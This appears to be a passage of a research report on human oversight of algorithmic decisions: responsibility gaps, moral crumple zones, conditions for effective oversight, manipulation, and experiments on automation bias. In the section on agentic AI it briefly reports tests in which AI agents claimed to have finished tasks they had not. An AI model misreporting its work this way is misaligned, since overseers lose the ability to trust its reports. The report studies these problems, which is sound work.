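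## Ethical arguments about responsibility, autonomy and dignity

Eric Loomis objected that he could not examine how COMPAS had arrived at his scores, and the court responded by setting conditions for using them. Whatever the conditions, people could still ask who should answer for a sentence if the score behind it was wrong, whether a judge who has read "high risk" has still made up her own mind, and whether a defendant has a right to a human judge.

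Ethicists answer such questions with arguments that combine moral premises, about what matters or what people owe each other, with factual premises, about how things are. If an experiment shows that a factual premise is false, the argument fails, though its conclusion may still be true for another reason. Experiments can't refute moral premises in this way. Some premises are mixed, such as the claim that an official had "enough" control over a decision. Researchers can measure how much control she had, but not how much is enough.

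### Machines that nobody controls

Much of the debate about responsibility for learning machines goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets this condition. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, a man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

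A machine that keeps learning after delivery doesn't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The argument is short:

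1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for outcomes they could not control. (moral)
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do. (factual, except for "enough")
3. It is therefore unjust to hold anybody responsible for those things. (conclusion)

Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap. He adds that society can't do without such machines and so must find another way to deal with the harm.

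The manufacturer knew that some of its lifts would occasionally strand somebody. Matthias rejects such statistical knowledge as an answer because it is no guarantee against a particular error. But people often answer for risks they knowingly impose on others, and Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, so the responsibility gap is narrower. Somebody is responsible for deciding to install a lift that would cause a few missed meetings, though perhaps nobody is responsible for this particular one. Similarly, whoever sets the line between "medium" and "high" on a risk assessment instrument can know roughly how many people it will wrongly send to jail, though not which ones.

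Matthias also considers having a human expert check every output, but he dismisses the idea because his example, software that diagnoses lung cancer, is meant for remote areas that have no expert. Courts and benefits offices, by contrast, always have an official who can take responsibility, and the danger is that she will be held responsible for too much.

### Blame for the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left two fairly young pilots in control. They had spent most of their careers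 monitoring aircraft that largely flew themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall, and neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish's argument needs a moral premise, that blame should be in proportion to control, and a factual one, that after an accident people blame operators more than their control warrants. Her evidence for the factual premise is a handful of well-known accidents and their press coverage, mostly American, which shows that this happens but not how often. She also discusses an exception, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case the press blamed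 the computer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had spent months on them and had found the manufacturer at fault.

The case that opens Elish's article has since ended. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. According to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The court heard that she had been streaming a television programme. Vasquez was therefore at fault, but American accident investigators found that Uber's development decisions had also contributed to the crash and that the company had not dealt with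 its operators' complacency. The case supports Elish only on the narrower point that the court punished Vasquez for a failure to which others had contributed.

Researchers can also test how control affects people in this position. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, but whether they are responsible also depends on the moral premise, since someone can feel innocent and be guilty, or the reverse.

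### Four conditions for effective oversight

If blame should follow control, an overseer needs real control before anyone can fairly blame her. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight with this in mind. The team includes computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and a psychologist. They hold that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

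- She has causal power, which means that she can actually change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- She has epistemic access, which means that she knows enough about the situation to see a risk and what would reduce it.
- She has self-control, which means that she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
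- She has fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk. Someone who oversees university admissions and strikes out highly ranked applicants because of their skin colour meets the other three conditions but not this one.

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and oversight is effective when that overseer also has the right intentions. An office that denies its staff any of the first three conditions loses the protection of effective oversight and has no overseer to blame. All four conditions come in degrees, and the researchers leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting.

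Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead define effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. The two definitions will usually agree, but a lifeguard at a pool where nobody gets into trouble can meet all four conditions without preventing any harm. Both groups warn against giving people responsibility without the means to act on it.

### If overseers almost never change an outcome

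Critics of human oversight often point out how rarely officials depart from a recommendation (real figures belong with the section on override records). Suppose somebody argues as follows:

1. It is wrong to hold officials responsible for decisions they could not control. (moral)
2. The officials in this office change almost none of the system's recommendations. (factual)
3. Officials who change almost none of the recommendations cannot control the decisions. (factual)
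4. It is therefore wrong to hold these officials responsible. (conclusion)

The office's records may well show that its staff change very little. The argument is weak where it infers what officials can do from what they do. Five hypothetical offices each handle 1,000 recommendations, and the staff's work changes five outcomes in each.

| Wrong recommendations | Why only five outcomes change | Condition that fails |
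|---|---|---|
| 5 | Staff read every file and catch every mistake | None |
| 100 | Staff have two minutes per file and can't see the applicant's documents | Epistemic access |
| 100 | Staff object to all 100, but a manager restores 95 of them | Causal power |
| 100 | Staff work such long shifts that they can't concentrate | Self-control |
| 100 | Staff have the time and the documents but don't bother to look | Fitting intentions |

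The argument fails for the office with five mistakes, whose staff are in full control. It also fails for the staff who don't bother to look, because they could have changed the outcomes and deserve blame for the 95 mistakes they let through. In the other three offices the conclusion holds for the staff, but somebody else set the workload, restored the recommendations or drew up the shifts. That person had control, so there is no responsibility gap either. A gap in Matthias's sense would require mistakes that nobody, including the managers and the developer, could have foreseen or prevented.

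The override rate is 0.5% in four of the offices, and it would look the same in the office with the interfering manager to anyone who saw only the final decisions. To tell the offices apart, a researcher could add recommendations she knows are wrong to the queue, and record whether staff object and whether their objections take effect. If staff miss the planted mistakes, she could offer a bonus for each one found. If they then found more, that would suggest they had been able to find them before. If more time and the full documents helped but the bonus didn't, the problem would more likely be access to information.

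Suppose that staff miss the planted mistakes even when they are rested, motivated and fully informed. It would then be unfair to blame them, and the office could no longer defend the system by pointing to its human overseers, only by its error rate. The office might still be justified in using the system, which may make fewer mistakes than officials working without it. The experiment doesn't settle the moral question of whether fewer mistakes are worth the loss of a person who can answer for each decision.

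Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to secure by changing software or shift patterns. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) hope to cultivate them through practice, an idea drawn from virtue ethics and from the way early monastic communities reached decisions. They ran three pilots in 2024, with 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, 20 participants in an AI ethics workshop in Germany, and 15 students at a German university. Participants considered an AI application, such as an assistant that the company was testing on its own managers, and wrote down concerns and one recommendation. They took turns reading their recommendations aloud while the others took notes without commenting. Each participant then chose a recommendation made by someone else. The company group, which had half a day instead of the 90 minutes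 given to the others, then agreed on a ranked list.

The employees rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness, and the company used the results to develop its assistant further. The workshop participants, who worked on a fictional case, tended to fall back on stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Nobody in the pilots oversaw a system, there was no comparison group, and the two researchers moderated the sessions themselves. The pilots show that people will do such exercises and mostly like them. The planted recommendations could be used to test whether an official who has done one catches more mistakes.

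### Answering for an agent's work

An official who reviews recommendations at least has a chance to object, but AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal on their own, often leave no such chance. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use the example of a research group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Each time the agent declines a meeting, the decision is easy to justify, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of the agent, and reviewing the overall pattern afterwards may be too late to help the students.

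Their solution is to do much of the oversight in advance. The group leader writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations should guide it and when it must hand a matter back to her. She then repeatedly inspects what it did and revises these instructions. If a student loses out, the question is whether the group leader's instructions and inspections were adequate to her role as a supervisor.

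This account also challenges the moral premise behind the responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues distinguish blame from answerability, the duty to explain and justify what happened. They argue that the group leader is answerable even for harm she could not have foreseen, because she could have taken precautions against harm of that type. If she has a complete justification or a good excuse, nobody should blame her, but she still owes the student a reply. If the agent failed to follow adequate instructions, its provider is answerable too. On this view, someone is always answerable, so no responsibility gap remains.

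How convincing this is depends on what one thinks was missing. It gives an explanation to a student who wanted one, but someone who thinks that serious harm calls for a person to blame will say that the gap remains. Baum and colleagues do not claim to settle who should pay compensation. Elish's cases also suggest that newspapers and employers may not distinguish answering for a failure from being at fault for it, so the group leader could be blamed for failures of software she didn't build.

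The proposal also depends on agents being able to follow such instructions reliably. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the record so far is sobering, and cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They conclude that people should wait to deploy a high-risk system if its agents cannot reliably follow instructions. They also admit that written instructions and regular inspections could become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing anything.

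### Persuasion and manipulation

Responsibility concerns what happens after a decision. Autonomy concerns whether the decision was the person's own, and here the worry is steering. Since people influence each other all the time, the argument has to pick out the influence that is wrong. In their 2019 article *Online Manipulation*, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum contrast manipulation with persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Online manipulation, on their definition, uses information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The argument then runs:

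1. It is wrong to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. (moral)
2. This system does so. (factual)
3. The influence is therefore wrong. (conclusion)

Karen Yeung, who later helped lead the FATAL4JUSTICE? project, explained in 2017 why data makes such influence more powerful. A "nudge", a term popularised by the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, changes behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or changing incentives much. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges every customer in the same way. An online service can rearrange the choices for each customer and keep adjusting them as it collects data on what that customer responds to. Yeung called this a "hypernudge" and argued that notifying people and obtaining their consent was not enough to make it legitimate.

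Thaler and Sunstein reply to critics of nudging that every choice is presented in some way. A canteen has to put something at eye level. A risk report has to give the judge either the defendant's 30% chance of missing his hearing or his 70% chance of attending, and neither wording is neutral. This shows that influence alone can't be wrong, but not that all influence is equally acceptable. A developer who picks a wording because it is easy to understand is doing something different from one who tries out both and, without telling the judges, keeps the one that gets more defendants detained.

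Researchers could settle several points in that example by randomising the wording, comparing detention rates, and asking the judges whether they had noticed any effect and whether they would stand by their decisions once they knew about it. Experiments described later in this report do something similar with persuasive and flattering chatbots. No such experiment can establish whether covert influence is acceptable when it serves a good end, for instance if the wording led judges to release more people who then came to court.

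The definition does not cover risk scores, which are not covert in any ordinary sense because the judge can see them. Yet Sterz and colleagues point out that a high score makes people notice the information that fits it. A judge may know about this effect and still be unable to correct for it. If autonomy means deciding by one's own judgement, open influence can undermine it too, and a ban on hidden influence would not protect the judge.

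### A right to a human decision

Some people believe that a machine should not decide certain matters however well it does so. Article 22 of the GDPR partly reflects this belief. Its defenders often appeal to dignity:

1. The state owes people individual consideration when it makes decisions that change their lives. (moral)
2. Only a human being can give individual consideration. (mixed)
3. People therefore have a right to a human decision. (conclusion)

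"Individual consideration" may mean noticing what is unusual about a case, such as that the defendant's sister came to court to vouch for him, which the form has no box for. Researchers can test whether judges have this ability and software lacks it. Achtziger's remark that people sort others by stereotype gives some reason to doubt that judges always use it. "Individual consideration" may instead mean that the person deciding understands what prison is like, could one day be a defendant herself, and has to look at the man she sends there. In that sense, the premise is true of humans almost by definition, and accuracy figures are not evidence against it.

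Aziz Huq, a law professor in Chicago, examined the case for such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found it weak. Human decisions are also opaque, and they can be biased or depend on which judge hears the case. He suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. Matthias similarly observes that nobody can look inside another person's head either, which is why people rely on examinations and psychological tests.

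Huq's objection is strongest against people who want human judges because they expect better decisions. For people who value human judgement for its own sake, it shows that a right to a human decision may lead to more mistakes. In the invented example from the first section, the judge alone was right in 70 cases and the tool in 80, so a strict right to a decision by the judge alone would mean ten more mistakes per hundred defendants. Some of those mistakes would jail people who would have come to court, and their dignity matters too. Supporters of the right can accept the extra mistakes, or accept them for life sentences but not for bail. They could also make the right optional, so that each defendant chooses between the judge and the tool, but defendants can only choose sensibly if someone tells them how often each is wrong.

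A signature alone also does not satisfy the right. Staff with two minutes per file cannot consider each person as an individual, so defenders of the right have a reason to care whether staff catch the planted mistakes.

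## Experiments on whether people defer to algorithmic advice

Psychologists also study deference in the laboratory by deliberately making some of the advice wrong. In the standard experiment, participants answer a question alone, see some advice and answer again. The wrong advice is needed because participants who follow good advice may have recognised that it was good, whereas those who give up a right answer for a wrong one have let the advice replace their own judgement. Because the researchers know the correct answers, they can count how often participants follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance). Where the answers are numbers, they can calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far participants move towards the advice.

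Variations on this design measure different things. Some researchers give everybody the same advice but attribute it to an algorithm for one group and to a human expert for another. The comparison shows whether people defer more to machines than to other people, though both groups may follow bad advice far too often. Others show the advice to only one group and compare its answers with those of a group that saw none. This measures the overall effect of the advice but doesn't identify who changed their mind. In a review task, participants see the system's answer immediately and have to accept or correct it, as staff do in many offices. Someone who accepts a mistake in such a task might have made the same mistake without the system.

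### From cockpits to song charts

The research began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots and students used automated aids in simulated cockpits. They distinguished errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow the aid's advice although other instruments contradict it. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than students with no aid. Most later experiments can detect only errors of commission, because their participants always receive advice.

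In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the opposite problem, which they named algorithm aversion. Their participants chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

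Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) reported "algorithm appreciation". People estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

These results conflict less than their names suggest, partly because Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people the algorithm's mistakes, while Logg's participants generally received advice without learning how accurate it was. In Logg's experiments, the preference for algorithms was also weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with expertise in forecasting. Other researchers found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a date, than with tasks that seem objective.

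Seeing an algorithm make mistakes does not always make people less willing to rely on it, either. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 American online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the others, but this made no difference to how they treated the next seven. Each figure appeared next to its source table, so participants could judge it directly and had little need to consider the system's record. People cannot check a forecast this way until the event has happened.

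### Dutch citizens and officials

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports the three Dutch experiments that Kazim and Tomlinson cite as evidence against automation bias. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a second experiment with 904 people gave the same result. Participants may still have trusted the prediction too much, whichever source they believed it came from.

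The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice. An office's overall rate of agreement with the system can look acceptable even if the office follows wrong predictions for one group of clients and corrects them for another.

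In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither extra deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in both its date and its participants' occupation, so the data don't show whether the result reflects a lasting professional habit or a reaction to the news.

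### Risk scores and the defendant's background

Two American experiments found similar selectivity with risk scores. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had more than 500 online workers read short descriptions of defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some also saw a risk assessment instrument's estimate. These participants still predicted less accurately than the instrument alone, and they could not tell how accurate it or they were. Seeing the scores raised participants' estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

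Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a written case, varying whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information. Without that information, judges were less likely to imprison the poor defendant (about 46%) than the affluent one (about 60%). With it, the likelihood rose to about 61% for the poor defendant and fell to about 44% for the affluent one.

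Simple deference can't explain this result, because the same information should then have moved both sentences in the same direction. One explanation is that a judge who is thinking about blame may treat poverty as a reason for leniency, while a judge who is thinking about risk may see it as a sign that the defendant will offend again. If so, the assessment changed the question that judges asked themselves, which is closer to steering than to deference. No one was actually sentenced in either experiment, and Skeem and her colleagues could not determine which sentences were right, so their result concerns fairness, not accuracy.

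### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the standard design to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

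| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public (3.9% against 9.0%), and the difference is too large to be chance. But both percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the denominators appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. (If 702 people each play five easier rounds and four of the nine conditions involve AI advice, there should be about 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the table.) The last row corrects for this and for differences in age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. Even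 the percentages in that row include people who had no right answer to give up because their first answer was already wrong.

The 45% needs more caution than Kahn and colleagues give it when they conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, the cadets "rejected" it in 229 of roughly 258 such rounds, or nearly nine in ten. In many of those 229 rounds they must have agreed with it from the start. The cadets were right 77% of the time in the practice rounds. At that rate, about 200 of the 229 would be cases of agreement, leaving some 30 refusals in about 60 rounds where the advice could have helped. The public scored only 52% in practice, so its similar figure of 45% may include many more real refusals. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence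 in one's first answer. They recorded the first answers, so a reanalysis could give the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance directly.

Kahn and colleagues think that military training, including training with AI, made the cadets more discerning. Consistent with this, cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public changed its answers about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). But the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years of growing exposure to AI tools. The cadets were also more likely to be men and to study science or engineering. Statistical adjustment can reduce the effect of such differences without removing it, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

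The public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In that survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a short introductory course could make staff more deferential than no course would.

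### Pathologists against the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years of experience, on a task from their own work. They looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test on too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with predictions from a working AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the researchers did not need to plant mistakes. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

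In 67 of the 560 decisions with AI, a participant sided with the system by crossing the 25% line, the threshold that matters for testing. In 29 of these cases the system was right and corrected a mistake. In the other 38, or 7% of all decisions with AI, the participant gave up a correct assessment. Even so, estimates were on average about two and a half percentage points closer to the truth with the system than without it.

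Participants had only ten seconds per image for half of the task. They abandoned a correct assessment in 19 of 280 decisions with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. The resulting mistakes were larger under time pressure, with an average error of 28 percentage points against 19, but this comparison is uncertain because each group had only 19 cases. Participants also moved further towards the system's estimate under time pressure. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may reflect how much a pathologist's estimate by eye varies from one fortnight to the next.

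Over the whole experiment, participants gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the system's 0.44, close to the 0.45 that Logg and her colleagues had measured. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, but a weight near the benchmark of 0.5 isn't in itself a mistake. The stronger evidence of bias is that the system's estimate influenced people even when it was worse than their own, although less than when it was better.

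### What makes people check

People are better at catching mistakes that are easy to check. Beck and colleagues planted several types of error in their greenhouse gas figures. Participants corrected 82% of the figures with wrong or swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year of the table, but only 31% of those they couldn't recognise as wrong without understanding the rules on which emissions to count. Because this was a review task, the errors they missed reflect both deference and ignorance of the rules. Both harm an office's clients equally, but they need different remedies, since an official who doesn't know the rules won't find the mistake however suspicious she is.

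The effort of correcting a mistake affects whether people reject it, even when the mistake is obvious. Participants rejected fewer of a system's figures when rejecting one meant entering the correct figure themselves. They let more of the system's mistakes through but also made fewer needless corrections, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An overworked benefits officer who approves a recommendation because rejecting it means an extra form is avoiding the same kind of effort.

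A system's usual reliability can make people more likely to miss its rare mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a tool may therefore make the people using it less watchful.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly, but Rosbach and colleagues cite another experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Reading advice and checking it both take time, so the effect of a deadline probably depends on which step people skip.

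Expertise generally reduces reliance. In the pathology study, each step up in experience (from under five years to five to ten years, for example) was associated with a drop of 0.06 in reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. People who felt sure of their first estimates also relied on the system slightly less. Those who felt sure of their final estimates relied on it more, although agreeing with the system may have made them feel more certain. Lower reliance helps only when the advice is bad. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

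Experts often have information that the system lacks, but they do not always use it well. *Discretion in the Loop* also cites experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose participants tended to give the algorithm's judgement and their own much the same weights each time. They therefore relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was valuable and too little when it wasn't. For example, a judge who has just heard a defendant's sister promise to bring him to court should give the algorithm's risk score less weight than usual, but a habit of always averaging the two in the same way would prevent this.

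Attitudes towards AI were strongly associated with performance in Beck's experiment. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more figures that were already right. This is only a correlation, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Their advantage also depends on how often the system errs. Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, which rewarded suspicion. If the system were wrong one time in fifty, the same sceptics might do more harm than good.

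Accountability is one of the few influences that researchers have varied directly. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to answer for their performance. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisations that use such systems, suggests that giving staff direct contact with the people affected by their decisions could have a similar effect. What people answer for matters, because an office that holds its staff to account for the number of files they close gives them a reason to check less.

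### Remedies that worked in the laboratory

Explanations are the most commonly proposed remedy. When Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) added explanations to an AI system's advice, participants became more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, as in the study of explanations described in the first section. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same effect with chatbots in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a chatbot's responses. Supporting explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

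Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that explanations sometimes help because people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to lose by simply accepting it. They tested this by having participants solve mazes with AI assistance. Over-reliance fell when the explanation made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze oneself, and also when a correct answer paid more. A list of sources helps a chatbot's user in the same way, whereas a fluent paragraph of reasons adds reading without making the answer easier to check. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, similarly concluded that designs that make people verify the output independently work best, and that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

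Asking people for their own answer first is one way to make them think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the advice more than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who generally enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. An employer who chooses software based on what staff like may therefore reject the design that best reduces over-reliance.

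The standard experiment asks participants for their own answer before showing them the algorithm's advice. Judges who see an algorithm's score first may therefore defer to it more than laboratory participants do.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an algorithm that takes a person's prediction as input and gives advice only when the advice is expected to improve it. People who received advice all the time responded to it weakly and often failed to notice when it was most useful. Those who received it only at selected moments responded more strongly, made more accurate predictions and kept more of their own strengths. However, someone who learns that the system gives advice only about mistakes may take a lack of advice as approval, and could then commit the errors of omission that Mosier and Skitka saw in the cockpit.

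Chatbots can also express doubt. In an earlier experiment by Kim and her colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. The effect was weaker and not statistically significant for impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear". With a real system, the benefit depends on whether it expresses doubt when its answers are wrong.

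Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. Higher pay for correct answers reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, but Beck and colleagues found no clear effect from a bonus for the most accurate tenth of their participants. The bonus was only 75 pence, and a bonus can't help people who don't understand what they are checking.

The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, has a fairly simple remedy. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The decision is then shared, at least formally, but an office could use the same method to make staff comfortable with a system while leaving them almost no influence over the result. People's willingness to use a system is therefore a poor measure of their control over it.

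Researchers have proposed other measures, for which there is little evidence so far. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, mention teaching people how to use AI well, and "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its employees trust its AI systems too much. They also conclude that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A drill would let an office measure its own rate of over-reliance, which is more useful to it than an average from studies of pilots, students and pathologists.

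### Months, stakes and managers

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the longest involved two sessions two weeks apart. People who use a system every day may learn its weaknesses or stop looking for them, and they can also lose the skill needed to spot them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. They describe the evidence on such long-term effects as thin. An experiment that compares people's first and final answers on a single day cannot detect whether their first answers get worse over time.

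Even a longer experiment could mismeasure how much people defer to a tool if it showed them advice in only some cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to a tool's advice as she receives it in a larger share of her cases. An experiment that randomly provided advice in half of her cases would measure her response at that share, but a court that adopts the tool will provide advice in all of them. Researchers could test whether the share matters by giving some judges advice in a quarter of their cases and others in three quarters.

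Real stakes could make people defer to algorithmic advice more or less. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade, and no patient's treatment depended on the pathologists' estimates. A judge who can send someone to prison has more reason to read the file carefully, but also more reason to protect herself. If she releases a defendant rated "high" and he commits a crime, her name will be in the newspaper. If she follows the rating and detains someone harmless, probably nobody will ever know. Laboratory participants usually lose the same amount for either mistake.

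Participants in these experiments also have no managers. Kahn and colleagues point out that if soldiers follow standard procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from any bias in the person at the screen. They suggest that team experiments could test this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, likewise want research on algorithms in government to cover organisational and institutional challenges as well as cognitive biases. Researchers can reproduce some of these pressures, for example by making participants justify every override to a supervisor, but it would be harder to reproduce a supervisor's power over their next contract.

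## Experiments on whether algorithmic systems steer people's judgements

Suppose a court randomly chooses which judges get a risk assessment tool, then withdraws it after a year. If the judges who used it continue to detain more people than colleagues who never saw a score, the difference would show that the tool had steered them. They no longer have its advice to defer to, so using it must have changed how they judge.

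In experiments on steering, participants typically do something with a system, such as writing a post or holding a conversation, without being asked to judge its advice. Researchers then measure a belief, preference or act and compare it with that of people randomly assigned to a neutral system or to none. A participant's own first answer can't serve as the baseline, as it can in research on deference, because the system may already have influenced that answer.

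Researchers often report the result as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). If *d* is 0.2, about 58% of the people who used the system score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the system had no effect. Researchers also have to rule out demand effects, which arise when participants guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want.

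### Recommended faces

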